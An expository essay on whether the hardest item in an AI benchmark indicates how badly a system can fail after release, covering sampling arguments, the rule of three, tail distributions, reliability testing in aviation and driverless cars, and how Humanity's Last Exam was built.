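# Whether the hardest item in a benchmark shows how badly an AI system can fail in real use

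## The claim and the two arguments for it

Developers and researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. An item may be a question, an image, a programming task or a driving scenario. The result is usually an average over all the items, but evaluators sometimes look instead at the item with the worst result and treat it as a sign of how badly the system could fail after release.

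Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 medical questions, asking each one 100 times. The chatbot never answers most of them dangerously, but it gives a dangerous answer to the worst one 4 times. The company then releases the chatbot to several million people, and a manager infers that no user's question will get a dangerous answer more than 4% of the time. This gap in scale is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while released language models process billions a day.

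The manager is comparing failure scores, which measure how badly a system does on a case, for example by its probability of failing or the size of the harm. The 4 in 100 is what Jones and colleagues call an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. The hardest item is the one with the worst result, either for one system, as here, or across many.

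The other side of the comparison is the deployment distribution, which is the set of cases a released system meets, each weighted by how often it occurs. Its tail consists of the rare cases with the highest failure scores. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats the deployment distribution as part of any claim about a system, because the distribution defines which cases the claim is about. For example, makers of driverless cars specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a car may operate, and more evidence is needed to extend good results under those conditions to others.

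Anyone worried about rare disasters has a sensible reason to look at a benchmark's worst item rather than only its average score. An average gives every item the same weight. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (2021) points out that it therefore responds most to failures on common kinds of case and least to failures on rare ones.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

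A worst case is the highest failure score over some set of cases, and people use the phrase for at least three different sets.

Nobody can test every possible input, as Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Formal verification aims to make such testing unnecessary by proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated constraint, but its methods scale poorly to modern systems or work only where engineers can specify correctness precisely. Testers can also search for failures by adjusting the input until the system fails. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input.

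The worst case can also mean the worst result in a given number of real uses. Jones and colleagues define the "worst-query risk" as the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries drawn from the deployment distribution. A system has no single worst-query risk, because the maximum tends to rise with *n* and will generally differ between two batches of a million queries. The manager in the example needs this quantity.

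The phrase can also refer to the worst-served group. Here the evaluator averages the failure score within each group of users, such as the speakers of one language, and takes the highest average. Researchers have seldom reported these group averages. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined 200 papers from leading computer vision and language processing conferences. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, few broke the results down by subgroup.

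A system can rank first under one of these meanings and last under another. In the invented figures below, the failure score is the probability of a dangerous answer, so lower is better.

| System | Highest score over all possible inputs | Highest score in a million real uses | Average score for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 (3rd) | 0.05 (1st) | 0.02 (2nd) |
| B | 0.60 (2nd) | 0.60 (3rd) | 0.01 (1st) |
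| C | 0.30 (1st) | 0.30 (2nd) | 0.08 (3rd) |

System A always fails on one string of nonsense characters that no user will ever type. System B does badly on a question that a few people in a million ask. System C has no weak point as bad as either, but it gives mediocre answers to everyone who writes in one particular language.

### The hardest item and the most harmful failure

Difficulty and harm are separate properties of a case. For example, one of the 1,000 medical questions asks for the name of a rare enzyme disorder from a list of symptoms. The chatbot gets it wrong 90 times in 100, and the doctor who asked loses ten minutes checking. Another question asks how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. Nearly every system answers correctly, and this chatbot gets it wrong once in 1,000 times, but a person who follows the wrong answer may end up with liver failure.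 If the lost time counts as 1 unit of harm and the liver failure as 10,000, the expected harm per answer is 0.9 units for the hard question and 10 for the easy one.

A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong will single out the enzyme question. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* criticizes common testing practice for treating all failures as equal, and gives the example of a vision system that misidentifies a person as an animal. Hutchinson and colleagues found the same problem in the standard metrics. Accuracy does not separate false alarms from misses, and the F1 score, a common summary of both kinds of error, stays the same if their counts are swapped. So a claim about the "worst" item needs to state how failures were scored.

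### The sampling argument

One case for the manager's inference borrows its logic from opinion polls:

1. The benchmark is a faithful miniature of real use: each kind of case has the same share in both.
2. The benchmark has enough items for the miniature to include the tail.
3. The result on each item correctly records how the system did.
4. Cases after release keep coming from the same deployment distribution.
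5. Therefore the worst item shows roughly how bad the worst of real use will be.

Nguyen states the general idea when he describes benchmarks as approximating an impossible test of every input through "a sufficiently representative set of examples". Much depends on the word "representative", and two American statisticians, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, devoted four papers to it in 1979 and 1980. By the account of Fienberg, Stigler and Tanur (2007), in *The William Kruskal Legacy*, the papers traced how probability sampling grew out of a loose and poorly defined notion of representativeness. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, summarise the six uses of "representative sample" that the two men found:

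- praise for the data, with no reasoning behind it;
- the absence of selective forces, so that nothing favoured some members of the population over others;
- a miniature of the population, with the same proportions;
- a typical or ideal member of the population;
- coverage, meaning that the sample takes in the population's variety, whatever the proportions;
- a stand-in for a sampling method that the author describes later.

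The sampling argument works only if the benchmark is a miniature of real use, with the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A benchmark that only covers the range of cases would include the rare ones but leave their frequency unknown, and calling a benchmark representative merely as praise establishes nothing. Even a miniature matches real use only in some respects. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another, so a set of medical questions might match real use in its mix of illnesses and still be far too easy.

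The hope that a small sample will preserve a population's extremes goes back to the beginnings of survey sampling. In 1895 Anders Kiaer, the head of Norway's statistical office, began presenting his sampling method to the International Statistical Institute. According to Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, he offered it as a way to get an "approximate miniature" of the population, one that captured variation and extreme values as well as average conditions. According to Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, Kiaer picked 13 of Norway's 61 cities, chose streets in the capital by how many people lived on them, and told his enumerators to visit well-to-do, poor-looking and one-person houses as well as middle-class ones. He used judgement and census figures, with no explicit random selection. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy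 Neyman used Italian census data to show that this kind of purposive selection could give unsatisfactory estimates, and random sampling displaced it.

Benchmark designers still work more like Kiaer than like Neyman. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes them as selecting items purposively, usually for a spread of difficulty, clear questions and verifiable answers. But random selection would not guarantee a miniature of the population either. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, compares it to flipping a fair coin ten times, which may not give five heads. Chasalow and Levy add that no sample can match a population on every variable and combination of variables at once. Matching is harder with smaller samples, and hardest for rare cases. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, a one-in-a-million case has a proportional share of one thousandth of an item.

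A benchmark can lack the rare, hardest cases and still closely match real use by ordinary measures of fit. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a distribution of items along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They measure its distance from a target distribution by how much weight would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. That distance limits how much the benchmark can distort the gap between two systems' average scores, provided the gap changes smoothly with difficulty. But a small distance does little to ensure that the benchmark covers rare, hard cases. If a benchmark matches real use perfectly except that it lacks a one-in-a-million case, the distance is at most one millionth.

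For chatbots, there is some direct evidence of how well benchmarks match real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the users' queries. The paper concludes that a clean benchmark result is not evidence about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble the prompts of real attackers, which are a small part of the traffic but matter most for catastrophic harm.

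### The dominance argument

The other case for the inference does without a miniature. A bridge that carries a loaded lorry will carry a car, and nobody needs a representative sample of vehicles to know it. For an AI system the reasoning runs:

1. All cases fall into one order of difficulty that holds for every system: no system has a higher failure score on an easier case than on a harder one.
2. The hardest item in the benchmark is at least as hard as any case in real use.
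3. The system copes with that item, and the result correctly records this.
4. Neither the system nor the conditions of use change in a way that upsets the order.
5. Therefore the system will cope at least as well with everything it meets.

The two arguments use "hardest" differently. In the sampling argument, the hardest item is the one on which this particular system did worst, while the dominance argument needs an item that is hard for systems in general and that this system handles well. The arguments also favour different benchmarks. Adding very hard items makes a benchmark more likely to include something as hard as the hardest tasks in real use, which helps the dominance argument, but it also makes the benchmark less representative of real use, which weakens the sampling argument.

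Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can express this shared order of difficulty mathematically. Sun and colleagues used its one-parameter version to estimate difficulty in 25 benchmarks. In this version, each system has an ability, θ, each item has a difficulty, *b*, and the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). Because the probability depends only on θ − *b*, an item that is harder for one system is harder for all. A system with ability 3 has about a 95% chance of correctly answering an item of difficulty 0, and about a 99.3% chance for an easier item of difficulty −2.

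If the model holds, so does dominance, but dominance limits only the failure rate on each case, not the total number of failures. At 99.3% accuracy, a million uses of the easier kind would still produce about 6,700 wrong answers.

The model also assumes that all systems share one order of item difficulty. In a two-parameter version, items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones, so one item can be harder than another for a strong system and easier for a weak one. The estimates come from systems' answers to benchmark items and do not place real users' questions on the scale, so they cannot show that the hardest item is harder than anything in use.

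*The Benchmark Ceiling* ranks items by the chance that a competent human expert would answer correctly at the first attempt, which is not the scale many people have in mind when they call an item hard. Items that are harder for experts may not be harder for AI systems. Nguyen discusses "jagged intelligence", the tendency of AI systems to be superhuman at some tasks while failing at very basic ones. His example is language models that can solve research-level mathematics problems yet have answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. If difficulty is measured by human performance, this example contradicts the first premise. If it is measured by systems' own results, the decimal comparison counts as a hard item for those systems, but an evaluator can't know that it is hard until they find it.

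Success on a hard item can also be interpreted in more than one way. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a model that does well on a legal test. The model may be good at legal reasoning, or it may be good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is provided. Both descriptions fit every item in the test equally well, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding the current law. Adding more items of the same kind would not show which description is right.

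### The premises that evidence can test

Evidence can support or weaken five premises of the two arguments. The sampling argument depends on representative selection and a sufficient number of items, while the dominance argument depends on a shared order of difficulty. Both also require valid items and a stable environment. Most of the available studies examine groups of hard items, so they test these premises more directly than they test the single hardest item.

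Item validity matters more for identifying the hardest item than for calculating the average score. One wrong answer key among 1,000 items shifts the average by at most 0.1 percentage points, but it can determine which item looks hardest.

A stable environment has no distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use. Jones and colleagues assume for their forecasts that the two distributions are the same, but they note that this could fail if use changes over time, attackers adapt their queries to the model, or people use a system in new settings once they learn what it can do. Meanwhile, test sets stay the same. Hutchinson and colleagues found two papers that still used a collection of English text from 2003 to test whether software can recognise names.

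The system can also change. Reynolds distinguishes between a base model's answers on a benchmark, the output of a product that adds tools to that model, the work that remains after a person has reviewed that output, and the consequences of acting on that work. Good evidence about each step is not necessarily good evidence about the whole chain, because one study may end with a different system, population or outcome from the one the next study starts with. If the company in the example tested the bare model and then released it with a search tool, the tool could introduce dangerous answers that the bare model did not give, even to the same 1,000 questions.

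## How rare a case a test set can contain

The sampling argument is strongest when a benchmark is a random sample of real use. Suppose that the company with the medical chatbot draws its 1,000 questions at random from everything users will ask and grades every answer correctly, and that the pattern of use never changes. The only premise still in doubt is that 1,000 questions are enough to include the rare cases in the tail.

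### The chance that the next case is harder

The 1,000 test questions and the next question from a real user are all drawn at random from the same source, so each of the 1,001 is equally likely to have the highest failure score. The user's question therefore has a 1/1,001 chance of being harder for the chatbot than every test question. For a test of *n* questions, the chance is 1/(*n* + 1). This assumes that no two scores tie, and ties can only lower the figure.

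Statisticians use the same reasoning to predict many kinds of new observations. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) describes Hill's version, in which *n* past observations divide the number line into *n* + 1 gaps and the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of them. The hardest-item result is about the top gap. According to *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), predictions that use ranked observations in this way are right with exactly the stated probability for any continuous distribution.

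A single user's question has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being harder for the chatbot than anything in the test, but a company that answers a million questions should expect about 1,000 such questions. The chance that the test contains the hardest of all 1,001,000 test and user questions is 1,000 in 1,001,000, or about 0.1%. So even if the test is a perfect random sample, a manager who expects the chatbot to do no worse on any user's question than on the worst test item is almost certainly wrong, unless scores tie.

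The figure 1/(*n* + 1) is an average over all the tests the company might have drawn. *Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) treats the share of cases above the sample's maximum as a random quantity with expected value 1/(*n* + 1). An unlucky draw leaves a larger share. More than 0.3% of real use is harder than the hardest item only if none of the 1,000 items came from the hardest 0.3% of cases, which happens with probability 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. About one company in 20 would therefore get more than 3,000 questions per million that are harder than any in its test.

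None of this shows how much harder those questions will be.

### Whether the test contains a given type of failure

Evaluators may worry about a particular type of case, such as questions about one dangerous combination of drugs. If that type makes up a fraction *p* of real use, *n* items drawn independently at random from real use include no such case with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the test contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

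If a type of case makes up 1 in 100,000 uses, a test set of 1,000 items has about a 1% chance of containing an example, while a billion uses would include about 10,000. The test set would need about 69,000 items for an even chance of containing at least one example, and about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* does the equivalent calculation for eight public test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 items. The table gives the chance that a random test contains at least one such case.

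| How common the type is | 250 items | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 5% | 19% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

The test suites are large enough to include types of case that make up 1% of use, but far too small to include types that make up 0.001%.

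Real benchmarks fall short of the table's figures because their items are not independent. Designers often write many items from one template, and a system that passes one of them tends to pass the others. The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of items per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results on items that share one. With 25 items per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a benchmark of 520 items carries about as much information as 153 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* treats this correction as a rough approximation when failures are rare, but more exact methods also show that clustering makes a result with no failures more likely at any given failure rate.

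### The rule of three

The same formula also gives a limit on the failure rate when a system passes every trial. A system with failure rate *p* would pass all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out rates that would make the observed result less than 5% likely, so they find the limit by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

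By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. The approximation is good even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published the rule in 1983 for doctors, who often have to interpret a series of patients in which nothing went wrong. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Under the rule, the true rate of such injuries could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 based on one series and 12 in 100 based on another.

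*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates that an AI system's rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1 in 174 if it gives none in response to 520 test prompts, and 1 in 701 if it gives none in response to 2,100. At a rate of 1 in 701, a chatbot that answered a billion queries would give about 1.4 million harmful answers. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts without a harmful answer.

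The bound means that if the true rate were any higher, a run of this length with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. Calculating that chance would also require an assumption about how plausible different rates were before the test.

### How fast the worst case grows

The rule of three limits how often failures happen. How bad the worst of them will be depends on the shape of the tail.

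*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes the worst of *n* cases using the score that a random case has a 1/*n* chance of exceeding. The actual maximum of *n* cases exceeds that score about 63% of the time, so the score is a typical value for the maximum, not an upper limit.

For a unit exponential tail, the probability of a score above *x* is e^−*x*. Setting this equal to 1/*n* gives a typical maximum of ln *n*, so each tenfold increase in the number of cases adds about 2.3 to the maximum. For a Pareto tail with exponent 2, the probability of a score above *x* is 1/*x*² and the typical maximum is the square root of *n*, so a hundredfold increase in cases multiplies the maximum by ten. The last row of the table is for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

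| Shape of the distribution | 1,000 cases | 1 million cases | 1 billion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |

In the exponential example, the worst case in a billion uses is three times as bad as the worst in a test of 1,000 cases. In the Pareto example, it is 1,000 times as bad. With an even spread it is hardly any worse, because the test has already come close to the ceiling. A probability of failure cannot exceed 1, but the manager's chatbot, at 4%, is far below that ceiling. Harm in money or lives may have no ceiling that matters in practice.

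Comparing the hardest item's score with the scores just below it can help show which of these shapes applies, since the top score alone does not. In a test of 1,000 cases with the exponential tail, the tenth-highest score is typically about 4.6, and the highest is about one and a half times that. With the Pareto tail, the tenth-highest is typically about 10, and the highest is about three times that. Researchers use this kind of information when they fit a curve to a test's top scores to forecast the maximum at larger scale.

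But a test can misrepresent the tail. Schwarzer and Niekum point to mixtures, in which nearly all cases follow one well-behaved distribution and a few come from a much worse source. If that source is rare enough to be missing from the test, the test scores won't reflect it. They also examined four scores on real chatbot conversations, including reply length and a toxicity rating, and found that the tails differed greatly between scores and between sample sizes. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that one kind of failure has the same tail shape as another.

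### What pass/fail scoring hides

A benchmark that records only passes and failures loses the information about the shape of the tail, because a narrow pass gets the same mark as an easy one. The worst recorded result is "pass" until the first failure and "fail" from then on.

Suppose the medical chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question 1 time in 1,000 and to another 1 time in 10 million. If the company asks each question 100 times, it has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answers to the first and is almost certain to see none to the second. If users then ask each question a million times after release, the chatbot will give about 1,000 dangerous answers to the first and probably none to the second.

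Many evaluations take far fewer than 100 answers per question. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) first took three answers to each prompt from each of several models. All three answers were safe in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. Even the model that failed most often, in about 32% of its answers, showed no failure on roughly two-thirds of the prompts. But a prompt that draws an unsafe answer 1 time in 10 has a 73% chance of drawing three safe answers in a row. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact 95% upper bound on a prompt's failure rate after three safe answers is 63%.

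A failure rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts prompts or answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the safety results that Anthropic published for Claude 2, one of its early chatbots. Anthropic took five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn an answer worse than a standard refusal. For one of those four, about half the answers were bad. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad in total, so readers can estimate the share of prompts that drew a bad answer but not the share of answers that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

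### Koopman's two worlds

A single rare type of failure may do little damage overall, but there may be a great many such types. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, used a simple example to show why this matters for driverless cars. In two imaginary worlds, a car meets one unsafe "surprise" per million miles:

- In one world there are 100 types of surprise, and each comes up once every 100 million miles.
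- In the other there are 100,000 types, and each comes up once every 100 billion miles.

A developer tests the car for a billion miles and fixes every problem that turns up. In the world with 100 types, the car meets each type about ten times, and the chance of missing at least one is about 0.5%. If all the fixes work, the developer has probably removed every surprise.

In the world with 100,000 types, a billion miles also produce about 1,000 surprises. Almost all are of different types, so the car has met about 1% of all types. After the developer fixes these, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

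Testing turns up about 1,000 surprises in both worlds, but a developer can tell the worlds apart by how often a surprise repeats an earlier type. In the world with 100 types, nearly every surprise is a repeat. In the world with 100,000 types, only about five of the 1,000 are. A developer who keeps finding new kinds of failure and rarely sees an old one has reason to think that most kinds are still to come.

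Koopman calls the second situation a heavy tail. Here the phrase refers to the number of rare types, whereas with the Pareto distribution it refers to how bad the worst cases are. A car could have a heavy tail in one sense but not the other.

Whether unusual situations on real roads follow a heavy-tailed distribution is an empirical question, and Koopman's 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a blog post, argues only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing failures as they occur. Koopman makes a more definite claim in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that the number of unusual situations is infinite for practical purposes. One reason is that ordinary things combine in unusual ways. For example, a person with a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign may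 be waiting to cross, and the car should stop and then go. A construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole wants the car to stay where it is. Training data may include many people, poles and stop signs without including both of these scenes.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Koopman's arithmetic may also understate the developer's difficulty, because it assumes that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini describe evidence that in some large systems, after a long history of repairs, a new fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

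### Testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced the problem of very rare failures long before chatbot benchmarks existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. If they tested 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

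Fixing faults along the way does not shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli studied a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 98% after one repair to 0.08% after six. They assumed, in the program's favour, that this trend would continue indefinitely. Even so, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The common faults show up early, and each remaining fault is harder to find than the last. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, that average had grown, but the total testing time was 70 times as long.

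Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should conclude when a system never fails during testing. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the tester considered every failure rate equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. A tester would need to observe a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more. The formula for the chance that a test included the worst of all cases has the same form.

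#### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers usually know something about what they have built before they test it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such outside knowledge is especially valuable when a test has found no failures, partly because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. For driverless cars, *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) suggests that this knowledge could come from similar systems, the car's record on more common hazards, or simulation.

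Littlewood and Strigini accept the principle but find that it seldom helps enough. In their worked example, a tester wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the tester must believe before the test that the chance is already about 46%, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from something other than the test.

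The usual sources of further evidence are too weak to make up for what testing cannot show. A development method's good record is some evidence, but if engineers start with no opinion of the method and it succeeds ten times out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product will fall short. Formal verification is not enough either, because a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

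Engineers have also tried building several versions of a program separately and using the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found many more joint failures than it would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every version, so a failure by one makes a failure by another more likely. This gives some support to the shared order of difficulty that the dominance argument depends on, but only as a tendency.

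Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no measure of stress comparable to the weight of a lorry on a bridge. They say it fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", so a program that handles its heaviest load may still fail on a light one.

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system, and a nuclear shutdown system with a few lines of code is very different from a national air traffic control network. Faster computers had also made much longer simulated tests practical. But as the number of trials grows, it matters more whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also gave more weight to evidence that a system has no faults at all, which good design and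 proof can provide even without a figure for the failure rate.

How much this helps with AI depends on how well engineers understand the system they are testing. In a 2018 talk, Koopman listed "no design insight" among the problems of machine learning. Engineers who cannot explain why a system works have less knowledge to add to its test results.

### Failures and passes as evidence

If a system fails an item and the scoring is correct, the system has a weakness, and no number of later passes can change that. If it passes, it may still have the weakness, and the evaluator has only learned something about how often the weakness shows. Butler and Finelli similarly said that experiments on very reliable software could show that a model of the software's failures was wrong, but never that it was right.

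A bad result on the hardest item is more useful than a good one. If users can meet the same case after release, the worst case in use is at least as bad as the system's true failure score on that item, though the result doesn't show how often users will meet it. A good result doesn't limit how badly the system can fail in use.

A test with no failures can be stronger evidence about how often a system fails than a test with one failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares the hypothesis that a chatbot gives harmful answers at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. Suppose the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the evaluator tries 520 prompts. No failures would favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. A single failure would also favour the lower rate, but by a factor of about 7, because a chatbot with a 1% failure rate would be expected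 to fail about five times. When failures are much rarer, a single failure is the stronger evidence. If the two rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, 520 prompts without a failure shift the odds by about 0.3% towards the lower rate, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate.

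## How benchmark items are chosen

The calculations so far assumed that the company with the medical chatbot draws its test questions at random from everything users ask. Benchmark designers rarely do this, and each rule they use instead affects how many rare, hard cases a benchmark contains and which ones.

### Four ways to choose items

Designers often build benchmarks from existing material that comes with answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes the programming benchmark SWE-bench as 2,294 problems from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults in it. Other designers reuse exams. Each AIME benchmark, for example, contains 30 problems from one year of an American school mathematics competition.

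When designers choose items for convenience, the hardest items depend on what people happened to record. SWE-bench cannot include a fault that nobody reported, and a school competition has few problems that its writers thought no student could solve. SWE-bench's GitHub problems came up in real work, but the collection doesn't show how often users of an AI programming tool would meet each kind. The scoring also hides how serious some failures are, because a wrong patch gets the same mark as a reply that expresses uncertainty, although only the wrong patch could break a program.

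Designers can also ask experts to write new items, which can be harder than anything in an existing exam. The hardest items are then ones that experts find difficult and know how to mark. There may be few of these, because *The Benchmark Ceiling* assumes that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, as few people can write the hardest ones. Experts may also overlook questions that seem too easy to be worth asking, such as whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or how much of a common painkiller an adult can take in a day.

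Some designers keep only the items that current models get wrong. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of photographs that an image classifier mislabelled. Such a benchmark consists almost entirely of very hard items, but they were selected because particular models got them wrong at a particular time.

Only a random sample from records of real use can preserve the frequency of each kind of case. If the medical company sampled its chatbot's logs at random, common questions would appear in roughly their real proportions and the rarest would mostly be absent. Any further selection would change the proportions. Deleting questions that only one person had asked, to protect privacy, would remove many of the rarest questions. Keeping only questions with one clear answer would exclude a frightened parent's muddled account of a child's symptoms. The company could also search the logs for unusual cases,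 as developers of driverless cars do with recorded drives, but the result would not show how common those cases are. A company with a new product has no logs to sample.

### The construction of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. Leading language models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, so those benchmarks could no longer measure the models' abilities precisely (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers therefore set out to collect questions that the models could not answer.

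Nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted. Each question needed a single, unambiguous answer that was hard to find online. The organisers barred open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction, so the benchmark does not test for some of the most dangerous answers a chatbot could give.

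The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give the stages of selection:

1. Software put each question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and put text-only questions to o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A question with an exact answer had to defeat every model. For multiple-choice questions the article gives two versions of the rule: at most one model could be right, or the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.
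2. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that passed this check.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors to improve their questions, which left about 6,000 candidates.
4. The organisers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. They published 2,500 and kept others private, to detect models that had been fitted to the public set.

The reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, so some apparent failures may come from wrong answer keys. After release, the organisers removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

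None of these stages involved comparing the questions with what people ask chatbots. Mathematics makes up 41% of the benchmark, partly because the organisers chose to emphasise it, and biology and medicine together make up 11%.

### Failure rates after filtering

On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues describe such low scores as "partially by design", because the organisers tried to remove every question that existing models could answer.

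These four models had all taken part in the screening, yet none scored zero. Some of their correct answers were lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. A model that answers a question correctly half the time has a 50% chance of getting it wrong in the screening and then a 50% chance of getting it right in the later test. An evaluator who picks out a benchmark's hardest item faces the same problem, because the worst result may be partly due to bad luck.

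A filtered benchmark also does not show how often a system fails in use. Suppose one chatbot fails on 1 in 10 of its users' questions and another on 1 in 10,000. A designer takes random user questions and, for each chatbot, keeps the first 2,500 that it fails. If the chatbots always give the same answer to the same question, both will score zero on their benchmarks. The difference shows only in how many questions the designer had to try, which is about 25,000 for the first chatbot and 25 million for the second. No one can work out those numbers from the finished benchmarks alone.

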